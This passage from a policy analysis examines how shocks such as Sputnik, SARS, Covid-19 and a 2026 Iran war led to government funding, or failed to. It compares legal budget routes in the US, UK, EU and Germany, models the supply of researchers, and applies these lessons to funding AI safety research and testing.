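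Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act on 2 September 1958, 333 days after Sputnik's launch. Its supporters presented it as an answer to Soviet science, but some of them, including the Alabama congressman Carl Elliott, had wanted federal aid for students for years. Their use of the alarm over Soviet rockets to pass an older education plan fits Kingdon's account of policymaking. In its first year, the programme distributed $30.5 million for student loans to 1,201 institutions and awarded 1,000 graduate fellowships, according to the National Science Foundation (NSF 1959). Only 46 percent of the fellowships were in biology, the physical sciences or mathematics.

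The National Science Foundation's budget, often cited as an example of Sputnik's effect, was already growing quickly. It rose 142 percent in fiscal 1957, from $16.0 million to $38.6 million, and that year ended three months before Sputnik's launch. After the launch, it rose 168 percent, from $49.5 million in fiscal 1958 to $132.9 million in fiscal 1959. The later increase was nearly four times as large in dollars, so Sputnik probably did speed up the growth.

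Mazuzan, in *The National Science Foundation*, takes much the same view. In June 1957 the foundation had cautiously recommended that the government help universities pay for research laboratories. Its summer courses for science teachers were already running in all but five states. When the larger budget arrived, staff had a backlog of good research proposals they had been unable to fund. NSF (1959) reported that it had committed all but $4.4 million of about $137 million by the end of fiscal 1959. An agency without such a backlog would have found it much harder to commit the money that quickly.

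The wider increase lasted for years. Research spending by the Defense Department, NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission rose from under $5 billion in 1959 to over $13 billion in 1964, according to ARPA's history, which estimates that the earlier trend would have led to only about $6 billion. *Noah and Joseph Effects in Government Budgets* (Jones and Breunig, 2007) distinguishes sudden, large increases from long runs of generous or tight budgets, and American research had both a sudden increase and a run of generous budgets in this period. Sputnik was not the only cause of the growth. President Kennedy promised a moon landing in May 1961, shortly after the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit.

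Higgs's ratchet fits the later figures fairly well. Spending by the three agencies levelled off at $13 billion to $14 billion in the late 1960s and did not return to its 1959 level. The science foundation's budget fell from $500 million in 1968 to $433 million in 1969, which was still more than three times its 1959 budget. The decline was larger relative to the economy, with all American research and development, public and private, falling from 3 percent of national output in the mid-1960s to 2.3 percent in 1973.

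### SARS vaccines after 2003

SARS, a severe disease caused by a coronavirus, appeared in southern China in November 2002. The World Health Organization issued a global alert on 12 March 2003, and on 5 July it announced that health authorities had contained the outbreak. More than 8,000 people fell ill, and more than 770 of them died. Congress included $16 million for controlling the disease in an emergency spending law enacted on 16 April, 35 days after the alert.

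Vaccine research could not move that fast. A Chinese company began testing a vaccine on people in May 2004, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) started a trial with ten volunteers that December. By then the disease had disappeared. Companies had no obvious buyers for a vaccine, and researchers could no longer show that one prevented SARS, because nobody was catching it. Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist in Houston, told Congress in 2020 that his group had manufactured a SARS vaccine by 2016 but could not find money to test it on people. No regulator ever licensed a SARS vaccine, so of the five dates, this case lacks the one for a usable result.

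Politicians had paid only modest attention to SARS, even during the outbreak. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of new diseases in the Congressional Record and *The New York Times* in each quarter from 1995 to 2020. An increase of about 685 SARS cases was associated with 32 percent more newspaper stories but only 16 percent more entries in the Record, and the result for the Record was statistically weak. Congress responded more strongly to bird flu, with an increase of only about eight human cases associated with 32 percent more entries.

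Bird flu also attracted much more money than SARS. In November 2005 President Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for an influenza pandemic, and Congress provided $3.8 billion the following month. Bird flu probably did better because it kept returning, and because officials already had a draft pandemic plan and companies already made flu vaccines every year. The number of cases and deaths can't explain the difference, since bird flu had never infected more than 120 people in a year.

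Some SARS research continued. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, calculated in 2020 that NIH had spent nearly $700 million on coronavirus research since the outbreak. This included work on MERS, a related disease that appeared in 2012, which produced a way to stabilise the protein that coronavirus vaccines target. Moderna and Pfizer used the technique in their Covid-19 vaccines. But researchers lacked the money to take a particular vaccine through human trials, which cost more than laboratory work and are harder to justify without an outbreak. AI safety researchers could face a similar shortage if a government funds a test for one alarming type of model and then loses interest when developers replace that type.

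### Shocks that brought no money

Sputnik is famous partly because so much government spending followed it. Anyone who studies only shocks that were followed by large spending will overestimate how often shocks lead to spending, and may misjudge why some do.

Looking only at the shocks that brought in large sums can make a ready proposal seem more reliable than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 shocks bring in large sums, and that someone had a proposal ready in 9 of those 10. If a proposal was also ready in 60 of the other 90, then only 9 of the 69 shocks with a proposal led to large sums, or 13 percent. Without a proposal, the rate was 1 in 31, or about 3 percent. A ready proposal made large sums about four times as likely, but most shocks with one still didn't lead to them.

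Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, avoided this problem by including countries regardless of how they responded. They compared the frequency and severity of natural disasters in 85 countries between 2007 and 2011 with each country's own history, then examined how much each country's policies for reducing disaster risk improved from 2011 to 2015. Most countries reported progress, but those with more frequent or severe disasters did not improve more and, if anything, improved slightly less. Even countries with similar experiences differed widely. Chile and Japan both suffered unusually severe losses, but Chile's score rose by 0.85 on a five-point scale while Japan's barely changed.

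The finding seriously undermines the expectation that a large enough disaster will produce reform by itself. It is weaker evidence about spending, because governments scored their own policies and the scores do not measure budgets. A country might spend heavily on rebuilding after a flood without changing its plans for the next one. Healy and Malhotra's evidence that voters reward relief rather than preparedness suggests that many countries would do this.

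On 27 August 1957, five weeks before Sputnik, the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental missile. This was arguably more important militarily than Sputnik, since the missile could carry a bomb and the satellite could not. But many Americans dismissed the announcement as propaganda, and the reaction was much smaller than the one to Sputnik. The satellite was harder to dismiss because anyone with a suitable radio could hear its signal as it passed overhead. The missile announcement may still have contributed to the reaction in October by making people readier to believe the worst.

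Research on other disasters suggests that a single event is often not enough to change policy. DeLeo and colleagues cite work on floods in which policy changed after communities had been through several disasters. They also note that school shootings in the United States regularly draw attention without changing policy, because opponents respond by promoting their own account of the problem. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, by contrast, ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The public may be equally alarmed in both cases, so alarm alone doesn't reliably predict what a legislature will do.

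Birkland found a related difference between earthquakes and hurricanes, two of the four types of event he compared in *After Disaster*. When witnesses before Congress discussed a particular disaster of either type, they talked mainly about relief. His lecture notes on the research show that when witnesses discussed earthquakes in general, they talked mainly about the national programme for reducing earthquake hazards, but when they discussed hurricanes in general, they still talked about relief. Seismologists and engineers had a programme to defend and enlarge between earthquakes, and could ask for something specific when the next one came.

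## The legal routes for fast public money

Even when the public is frightened and a proposal is ready, an agency can spend only money that it receives through a legal route. These routes differ mainly in who must agree. American officials have four that are faster than the annual budget. They can move money that Congress has already approved, ask for emergency money, attach a provision to a must-pass bill, or use a budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The White House tried all four in 2026, largely because of the war with Iran that began on 28 February. By 5 December, 280 days into the war, Congress had still not approved the emergency money.

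### Moving money that Congress has already voted

An agency may generally move money within one account, which is called reprogramming, unless a statute restricts it. Moving money between accounts is a transfer and requires specific permission in law, according to *Transfer and Reprogramming of Appropriations* (Riccard and Fiorentino, 2023). The Pentagon calls both reprogramming. Each year, Congress lets it transfer several billion dollars for "unforeseen military requirements" (wording from the law, quoted by the Section 809 Panel, a commission on defence purchasing).

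A military service first finds a programme with money to spare, often because the programme is running late. The Pentagon's comptroller combines such offers into a request, the White House budget office clears it, and the defence committees of both chambers review it. In fiscal 2026 the committees expected to be asked first about any shift of more than $15 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Smaller shifts also need prior approval if they use the transfer authority or start a new programme, as the Department of Defense noted in one of its 2026 requests. An office that already tests AI models might therefore get an extra $10 million without asking Congress, while a new testing office would probably need the committees' approval for the same amount.

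Defence reprogramming requests can take months to decide. The Heritage Foundation's *Cumbersome Defense Reprogramming Process Hampers National Defense and Should Be Streamlined* cites one official panel's estimate of four to six months from first request to decision, and a Naval Postgraduate School study that found an average of 96 days for Navy requests. Outside defence, an agency may only have to notify the appropriations committees, often 15, 30 or 45 days ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer and Reprogramming of Appropriations*.

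On 29 June 2026, the Pentagon asked to move about $4.3 billion, mostly to pay soldiers and sailors. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon seeks to shift $4.3B* (2026) lists the programmes that would lose money, including $612 million for surveillance ships whose construction was behind schedule and $191 million for F-35 fighters. Late programmes are the easiest to take from because they could not have spent the money that year anyway, so a small agency with no delayed programmes has little to move.

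### Emergency money

A supplemental appropriation starts as an estimate inside an agency. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, reviews the estimate and combines it with others. Its director then writes to the Speaker of the House, and the appropriations committees draft a bill. The House can pass the bill by a majority, but the Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate. After the president signs it, OMB has up to 30 days by law to release the money to the agency.

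Congress can also designate the money as an emergency requirement, which exempts it from the limits in Congress's budget rules, so Congress does not have to find matching cuts. But any senator can challenge the designation, and keeping it then takes 60 votes. The president must also agree to it. In March 2025 President Trump declined to agree for about $2.9 billion in a spending law, so agencies could not use that money.

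Most of the early delay in funding the Iran war occurred before Congress had anything to vote on. On 4 March, four days into the war, Republicans in Congress confirmed that a request was being prepared, and early reports put it at roughly $50 billion, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). ABC News' *Pentagon seeking $200B more for Iran war, officials says* (2026) reported that the Pentagon sent the White House a figure of $200 billion on 18 March. Officials later called that too high but gave no other number. In May the Pentagon put the war's cost so far at about $29 billion, and appropriators repeatedly pressed the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to speed up the request. By then the Army's III Armored Corps had lost nearly $292 million from its training budget, according to Winkie's *Iran war spending drains US military budgets, triggering cancelled trainings, delayed maintenance*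 (2026).

OMB sent a request for $87.6 billion on 24 June, 116 days after the war began and 98 days after the Pentagon's first figure. CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimated in *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* (2026) that $32.7 billion of this was for the war. It based the estimate on past requests because the ten defence items came with almost no explanation. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported in *Iran War Has Cost the U.S. Nearly $38 Billion* that another $39.2 billion was for other national security work and $15.6 billion was for unrelated activities. The unrelated part included $11.1 billion for farmers, $1 billion to renovate Penn Station in New York and $600 million to maintain government buildings.

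The lack of detail gave opponents an argument against the request. In *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026), the Congressional Research Service could not tell whether some of the money duplicated the Pentagon's request for the following year, which already contained $95 billion for missiles and munitions. At a Senate hearing in July, Democrats asked why the Pentagon needed $67 billion when it had not yet committed $75 billion from a 2025 law. Hegseth answered that the 2025 money was for long-term projects such as shipbuilding. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the committee, said that much of the request "does not feel like an emergency".

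Fox News reported a different objection from some House conservatives, who wanted cuts elsewhere to cover the whole cost. Democrats mostly opposed the war itself, which Trump had never asked Congress to authorise, and Senator Chris Murphy said in June that the request did not have the 60 votes it needed, according to the Hindustan Times' *Pentagon Tells Lawmakers It Needs $80 Billion for Iran War* (2026). The items for farmers and New York were meant to attract votes and may have won a few, but they also let Murray describe the request as something other than a bill for the war.

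### Bills that have to pass

Supporters of a proposal that cannot pass alone can attach it to a bill that Congress can hardly reject. They usually choose a continuing resolution, because without one most agencies have to close. Trump signed the current one on 2 September 2026, and it runs from the start of the fiscal year on 1 October to 11 December. *Officer Ousters, a Cash Crunch and Iran Attacks* (Gould, 2026) reported that it left out the tens of billions of dollars that the Pentagon wanted for the Iran war. As of 30 November, none of the 12 regular spending bills had become law. The House had passed three and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*.

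A stopgap freezes budgets and blocks most new programmes. It can also slow existing work, because agencies that do not know how much they will eventually receive may delay hiring and awards, according to Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026). In early December negotiators were discussing another stopgap, to late March, but Congress had not passed it by 5 December. The White House proposed 31 March. If Congress accepts that date, any programme that exists only in the unfinished bills will have been delayed for half the fiscal year.

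Suppose a testing office had $10 million last year and a pending bill would give it $40 million (these numbers are invented). Under a stopgap to 31 March, it can spend about $5 million in the first six months of the fiscal year. If the bill then passes, it has $35 million, seven times as much, to spend in the second half. The office cannot safely hire people in October for a budget it may not get, so it will probably spend the money late, badly or on outside contractors. The same could easily happen to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, known until 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's regular funding for fiscal 2026 became law on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year (Congress, *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations*, 2026).

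Congress can write exceptions, known as anomalies, into a stopgap funding bill. An anomaly can be a single sentence that lets an agency start a programme or spend faster, so it is perhaps the quickest way to give a small new office both legal permission and money. In November the White House asked for anomalies that included $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence system, more than $21 billion for two submarine programmes and a change in the rules on hemp products. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, accepted that the list contained urgent security needs but warned that the hemp item would "threaten the entire bill", according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*.

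The request for war money also returned by this route. Senate Democrats led by Tammy Duckworth, Tim Kaine and Jeff Merkley offered to support new munitions funding in a stopgap that also barred spending on offensive operations against Iran. Republicans were receptive. In Jewish Insider's *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems to limit scope* (2026), Senator John Kennedy said that negotiators were "90% there", but they were still arguing about the amount and waiting for the White House. Business Standard's *US military seeks $45 bn to replenish dwindling munitions stockpile* reports that on 5 December the Pentagon's comptroller, Jules Hurst, put the need for critical munitions at $45 billion over two fiscal years, and that a senior House Democrat, Jimmy Panetta, expected the party to back a defence package of $65 billion to $100 billion. By then the original request was 164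 days old, and Congress had neither passed nor rejected it. Any package that eventually passes may be quite different.

Legislators also often attach proposals to the annual defence policy bill, but that bill only authorises spending, so supporters still have to secure the money separately. The CHIPS Act, America's subsidy programme for semiconductor factories, began this way.

### Reconciliation

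The fourth route, budget reconciliation, avoids the Senate's 60-vote threshold. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution that instructs certain committees to change spending or taxes by set amounts. Those committees write the provisions, and the budget committees combine them into one bill. Senate rules limit debate on the bill to 20 hours, after which a simple majority can pass it. Senators can strike a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose. A reconciliation bill could therefore pay for tests of AI models, but it probably could not require companies to submit their models for testing.

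Republicans used reconciliation to provide roughly $150 billion for defence in a law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025. The two chambers had agreed on the budget resolution 85 days earlier, on 10 April. The Pentagon had asked for the money, but it took another seven months to produce a spending plan, according to Defense One (2026).

In 2026 the administration requested $350 billion more by the same route, including $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, MeriTalk reported. House leaders decided to put the costs of the Iran war into this bill instead of an emergency supplemental, and in September the Pentagon's comptroller expected no approval before December, according to Shorouk News' *البنتاجون*. The Republicans then failed to agree among themselves, so the several months spent on a route that needed fewer votes produced no war money. House appropriators had already called the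 plan "risky and uncoordinated", partly because it paid for recurring purchases outside the yearly budget. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, after which any reconciliation bill will need their support and Trump's signature.

### Britain, the European Union and Germany

British ministers need far fewer people to agree. The Treasury leaves part of its planned spending unallocated, as the Reserve. A department can ask Treasury ministers for a share if it shows that it cannot absorb an unexpected cost itself. If they agree, its spending limit rises, and Parliament approves the change later with the other revised Estimates. Britain used the Reserve to buy equipment for Iraq and Afghanistan. In July 2006 ministers announced the purchase of about 100 Mastiffs, mine-resistant vehicles from a family that the US Marines later bought. The first reached Iraq around the end of the year,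 before Gates had made such vehicles the Pentagon's priority.

The Reserve raises a department's spending limit but does not give it legal authority to spend. A department that needs cash before Parliament votes can borrow from the Contingencies Fund and repay it after the vote. The law caps the fund at 2 percent of the previous year's approved spending. In March 2020 Parliament passed an act within two days that raised the cap to 50 percent for a year. Because AISI already exists, it could probably begin spending some of its extra £120 million from DSIT's existing cash and wait until spring for formal approval. The main obstacle is the Treasury, which can refuse, or agree and then recover the money from the department's later budgets.

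The European Union can act quickly only in special circumstances, because its ordinary laws need the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers vote. Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council adopt economic measures during severe difficulties if the European Commission proposes them. The measures need only a qualified majority in the Council (55 percent of member states, representing 65 percent of the population), and the Parliament has no vote.

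On 4 March 2025, a day after the United States paused military aid to Ukraine, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen proposed €150 billion in loans for defence purchases. The Council adopted the scheme, called SAFE, on 27 May, 84 days later. The Parliament supported more defence spending but objected to losing its say in the decision, and in August it sued the Council in the EU's highest court. Governments that wanted loans had to submit plans, and the Commission endorsed the first eight in January 2026. The scheme covers military uses of AI, among other things. But governments must repay the loans, over up to 45 years, and few finance ministries would want to borrow for research that might never produce revenue or equipment.

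Germany's government wanted to spend quickly on defence in 2022, but the constitution limited its borrowing. On 27 February, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Chancellor Olaf Scholz promised €100 billion for the armed forces. To borrow that much outside the limit, the government had to amend the constitution, which required two-thirds majorities in both chambers. It needed votes from the conservative opposition, which insisted that all of the money go to the armed forces and none to wider security projects. The fund became law on 1 July.

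Eva Högl, parliament's commissioner for the armed forces, reported in March 2023 that none of the fund's money had reached the soldiers in 2022. Parliament's budget committee has to approve every defence contract above €25 million separately, and the purchasing office had to prepare contracts for years of postponed needs at once. The fund paid out only about €6 billion in 2023. Slow payment does not mean that the fund failed, because it let Germany sign long contracts that a yearly budget might not have supported.

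### Six cases on the same dates

The numbers in brackets are days since the shock. Two shocks lack an obvious date. The Covid-19 count starts when the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. The CHIPS Act count starts on 1 January 2021, when the authorisation became law and roughly when carmakers started closing factories for lack of chips.

| Case | Shock | Request | Law | First contract or grant | First usable result |
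|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion after the September 2001 attacks | 11 September 2001 | 12 September (1) | 18 September (7) | First $5.1 billion released to agencies, 21 September (10) | Air strikes in Afghanistan, 7 October (26) |
| First coronavirus law, $8.3 billion | 30 January 2020 | 24 February (25) | 6 March (36) | $560 million for state and local health departments, announced 11 March (41) | Moderna vaccine authorised, 18 December (323) |
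| Zika, $1.1 billion | 1 February 2016 | 8 February (7) | 29 September (241) | $184 million for states and others, 22 December (325) | No licensed vaccine |
| German defence fund, €100 billion | 24 February 2022 | 27 February (3) | 1 July (127) | F-35 fighters, 14 December (293) | Light combat helicopter delivered, November 2024 (about 1,000) |
| CHIPS Act, $52.7 billion | January 2021 | 24 February 2021 (54) | 9 August 2022 (585) | First final award to a manufacturer, 24 September 2024 (1,362) | Chips from TSMC's Arizona factory, late 2024 (about 1,400) |
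| Iran war request, $87.6 billion | 28 February 2026 | 24 June (116) | None by 5 December (280) | None | None |

The last two columns are rougher and less comparable than the first three. The strikes on Afghanistan relied on forces America already had, Moderna's vaccine drew on later laws and much earlier research, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had begun building in Arizona before Congress approved the subsidies. Releasing money to agencies, as in 2001, is also an earlier step than signing a contract.

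The amount of money does not explain the differences in speed. Congress took a week to approve $40 billion and 34 weeks to approve $1.1 billion. The novelty of the problem does not explain them either, since funding for a new virus took five weeks, and replacing missiles is among the Pentagon's most familiar tasks.

In 2001 nobody in Congress disputed who had attacked the country, and neither chamber recorded a vote against the $40 billion spending bill. The bill was short and left most of the details for later. Congress could pass it within days partly because members had not yet decided how to spend half the money. The president could use the first $10 billion after consulting congressional leaders and the next $10 billion after 15 days' notice, but the remaining $20 billion needed another law.

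The White House was less well prepared in 2020. It asked for $2.5 billion, about half of it new, and wanted to take some of the rest from work on Ebola. Both parties thought this was too little, so appropriators wrote their own bill for more than three times as much, without the Ebola cut, and finished in 11 days. Only three members of Congress voted against it. Agreement evidently matters more than a good request, because a willing Congress can replace a bad one. In the Iran case, Congress was unwilling, and the request came late and with few details.

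Zika is the most informative of the six cases because the White House asked for money early and neither party blamed the other for the outbreak. The delay came from the provisions legislators attached to the funding. In June 2016 Republicans brought forward a $1.1 billion bill that would have taken money from Obama's health insurance law and kept a Planned Parenthood affiliate in Puerto Rico from receiving some of the funds. It would also have loosened rules on spraying pesticides and dropped a ban on Confederate flags in veterans' cemeteries. Democrats blocked it three times. Congress finally passed the money as part of a stopgap spending bill, without the provisions on Planned Parenthood and flags, and with spending cuts covering only part of the cost.

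In April 2016, before Congress had approved money for Zika, officials moved $589 million to the Zika response, most of it from Ebola funds. Government scientists began testing a vaccine on people on 2 August, eight weeks before the funding became law. The transferred money was therefore more useful for research than a larger sum still in dispute, though the transfer left less for preventing the next Ebola outbreak.

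Unrelated provisions also held up the CHIPS Act. The Senate approved $52 billion for semiconductors in June 2021 as part of a much wider bill about competition with China. The House passed a different wide bill in February 2022, and negotiators spent months on trade and other matters. In July leaders dropped most of the disputed parts, and a narrower bill became law within weeks. The parties had no dispute over cuts as large as the one over Zika, and they did not blame each other for the shortage. But legislators also had no fixed deadline for responding to a shortage that lasted for months, so the extra provisions were probably not the only cause of the delay.

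Every obstacle was present in the Iran case. Legislators disagreed about whether the country should be at war, some wanted cuts to pay for it, and the request combined munitions with farm aid and elevator repairs and took almost four months to arrive. Nobody can say how much each obstacle contributed, and six cases chosen partly because they are well known are not enough to determine it. The Zika case does suggest that unrelated items and demands for cuts can delay funding by months on their own.

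The legislative response to an AI failure could resemble that of either 2001 or 2026. If a hostile state used a model to shut down hospitals, legislators might agree within a day on whom to blame. If an American company's model accidentally shut them down, legislators might argue for months over whether the developer, the hospital or the absence of regulation was at fault, and whether taxpayers should pay for tests that the company could afford. A short funding request for an existing agency would avoid some other causes of delay, provided that nobody added an unrelated provision, such as one on hemp.

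## Turning new money into safety research

An agency with legal authority to spend still has to find people who can do the work. A field's absorptive capacity is how much new money it can turn into useful work in a given time. In AI safety, this may be small because the field is small. Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest philanthropic funder, funded only about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

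### How much of the money goes on higher pay

Suppose the number of safety researchers depends on pay, with an elasticity of supply *e*, meaning that a 1 percent rise in pay increases the number of researchers by about *e* percent. For larger changes, the number of researchers is proportional to pay raised to the power *e*. If the whole budget goes on pay, the budget equals pay multiplied by the number of researchers, so it is proportional to pay raised to the power 1 + *e*. Multiplying the budget by *k* therefore multiplies pay by *k* to the power 1/(1 + *e*), and the number of researchers by *k* to the power *e*/(1 + *e*).

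The table shows the effect of a fivefold budget.

| Elasticity | Number of researchers | Pay per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 2.9 times |
| 2 | 2.9 times | 1.7 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, most of the new money goes to higher pay, much of it for existing researchers. Tripling the number of researchers would take 27 times the original budget, compared with about five times at an elasticity of 2.

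The model leaves out employers of AI safety researchers other than the government. In a hypothetical example, a government employs 10 of the world's 100 safety researchers and quintuples its budget, while other employers' spending stays the same. Total spending rises by 40 percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, pay rises by about 25 percent and the field grows to 112 people. The government now employs 40 of them, but the other employers can afford only 72, down from 90. The government's staff has quadrupled, but 18 of its 30 extra researchers have in effect come from other safety work. In practice, AI companies would probably raise their offers to keep people, which would push pay up further.

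The model also leaves out timing, differences in ability among researchers, and the cost of computers, which take a large share of some research budgets. The supply of researchers responds least to pay in the first year, when an agency can hire only people who already have the skills. Students who start a doctorate because pay is high will finish several years later, perhaps after the money has gone. Pay can rise in the model, but public agencies often have fixed pay scales. An agency that cannot raise its offers may get hardly any extra researchers, and will either leave the money unspent or give it to contractors.

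Using American survey data on scientists' wages, *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that government research spending raised pay significantly, particularly for physicists, aeronautical engineers and others in defence-related work. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article about Goolsbee's findings. This contrast makes it more likely that the government's money caused the increases, since a general boom in engineering would probably have raised those engineers' pay too.

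Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high, because most research spending goes to salaries and the supply of scientists responds little to higher pay. A programme credited with 100 units of extra research would then have produced between 67 and 77. He also argued that public spending directly crowds out private research, because it raises wages even for companies that receive no government money.

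The supply of AI safety researchers may be more elastic than the supply of physicists was in the 1990s, because machine-learning engineers and some mathematicians can move into safety work without another degree. But the engineers' current employers are among the richest in the world, so a government shouldn't count on them moving.

### The doubling of American medical research

Between 1998 and 2003, the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of basic biological research, rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion a year. A coalition in Congress had wanted to double it over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five. Growth then almost stopped, and by 2007 the budget was worth 6.6 percent less than in 2004 after inflation (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009, *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*).

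NIH was well placed to turn new money into research, with an established system of expert review, thousands of laboratories to fund and several years' notice, but much of the increase went into larger grants. Between 1997 and 2003, the number of awards for new projects under its main grant scheme rose by 30 percent and their average size by 59 percent. The larger grants covered inflation and higher pay, but they also paid for junior staff and equipment, so the extra money was not all wasted. The number of senior scientists running their own laboratories barely changed, while the number of postdoctoral researchers rose quickly, with many of the new ones coming from abroad.

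It is unclear whether the country got much more science, because nobody knows how much research there would have been without the doubling. Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that it raised output, and note that biomedical publications from American laboratories kept growing at a steady rate after 1999. They also cite a comparison of scientists who narrowly won NIH grants between 1980 and 2000 with scientists who narrowly missed them. Winning made only a small difference to how much a scientist published. That result may understate the value of the money, because some of those who missed out probably found funding elsewhere and because paper counts are a poor measure of quality.

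The damage afterwards is easier to see. Scientists with previous NIH funding submitted 16,325 applications in 2003 and 19,822 in 2006, but their awards fell from 5,730 to 4,677. Their success rate dropped from 35 percent to 24 percent, and the rate for first-time applicants fell from about 21 percent to 15 percent. Many scientists responded by submitting more proposals, which left them less time for research and for reviewing one another's applications.

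Part of this would have happened even if the budget had held its value. Freeman and Van Reenen compare research to an expanding factory, which orders a lot of machinery while it is growing and much less once it is big enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 1,000 scientists and 5 percent leave each year, so it needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. To reach 2,000 in five years, it must hire 250 in the first year and 290 in the fifth. After that it needs only 100 a year. Universities that expanded to train nearly 300 people a year will then produce almost three times as many as the field can employ.

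They recommend growing slowly, since the disruption from adding laboratories and staff rises faster than the number added. If disruption rises with the square of the number hired, taking on 1,000 people in one year causes five times as much disruption as taking on 200 a year for five years. This is good advice for a government that wants a permanently larger research system. It is less persuasive when the danger is close, because getting results a year earlier may be worth some waste.

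### Operation Warp Speed

In 2020 the American government accepted a great deal of waste to move quickly. Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defence departments, aimed to deliver 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. The first contract in the table is the earliest vaccine award on the programme's list. The grants announced for state and local health departments on 11 March are excluded because they were not for vaccines.

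| Date | What happened | Days after the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | World Health Organization declares an international emergency, 30 January 2020 | 0 |
| Request | White House asks Congress for emergency money, 24 February | 25 |
| Law | First coronavirus appropriation, 6 March | 36 |
| First contract or grant (vaccines only) | $456 million for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, 30 March | 60 |
| First usable result | Regulators authorise Moderna's vaccine, 18 December | 323 |

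Regulators authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech a week before Moderna's, but Pfizer took no federal money for development. On 25 January, before Congress voted, officials drew $105 million from a reserve for infectious diseases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Coronavirus Preparedness and Response Supplemental Appropriations Act, 2020*. Operation Warp Speed began only on 15 May, after the health department had made some of the awards that it later listed under that name.

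The vaccine designs predated the large awards. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteers on 16 March, a month before the department made up to $483 million available to the company, according to HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*. Both the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that instructs cells to make a protein from the virus, which the immune system then learns to recognise. Scientists had spent decades working out how to keep the molecule stable and wrap it in fat particles that carry it into cells, according to *Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era*.

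*US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (2023) estimates the cost of that earlier work. Its lead author, Hussain Lalani, and his colleagues scored government grants by how closely they related to four innovations behind the vaccines, including the fat particles and the stabilised protein that came out of research on earlier coronaviruses. They found that the government spent at least $337 million between 1985 and 2019 on research that contributed directly to the vaccines. From the start of the pandemic to March 2022, it spent $29.2 billion on buying the vaccines, $2.2 billion on clinical trials, and $108 million on manufacturing and science, according to Health Policy Watch's *U.S. Government Invested $31.9 Billion in mRNA Vaccine Research and Procurement*. The early research was therefore about 1 percent of the total. The true share is probably higher, since Lalani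 called the $337 million conservative and the study found another $5.9 billion of indirectly related funding.

The emergency money let companies do several expensive things at once. A vaccine developer normally finishes one stage of testing before paying for the next, and scales up production late, because most candidates fail. Under Warp Speed, the government paid some companies to manufacture doses while trials were still running. If a vaccine failed, taxpayers would lose the money, but patients would be no less safe. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that developers mostly followed the usual steps on a compressed schedule. Officials also spread the risk over six vaccines that worked in three different ways.

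By the end of 2020 the two departments had committed about $13 billion, roughly two-thirds of it through "other transaction agreements", which let the parties negotiate terms for each project. These agreements probably saved some time, but it is hard to say how much because nobody ran the same programme under ordinary contracts.

The effect of purchases made before approval is also hard to isolate. On 22 July the government agreed to pay Pfizer up to $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. Pfizer's large trial began five days later, so the company must have been preparing it well before the contract. The order is more likely to have affected how many doses Pfizer made than how soon it had a working vaccine. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) separates companies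 that only sold doses from those, such as Moderna, that also received development money.

Even with so much money, the programme ran short of people and supplies. Managers at one vaccine factory told GAO they had waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that usually shipped within a week. Officials also asked for 16 defence staff to work as quality controllers at two manufacturing sites until the operators could hire their own. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the original goal.

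AI safety has no body of research quite as ready to use as mRNA research was in 2020, and no agreed way to judge success. A government could promise to buy a vaccine that passed a large trial because everyone knew what passing meant, but it would struggle to write a contract for a method that makes advanced AI follow human goals, because researchers still disagree about how to tell whether such a method works. It could much more easily order a narrower product in advance, such as a test of whether a model can break into a particular kind of network. For either product, it could fund several approaches at once, as governments did with vaccines, knowing that most will fail.

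### Hiring and access to models

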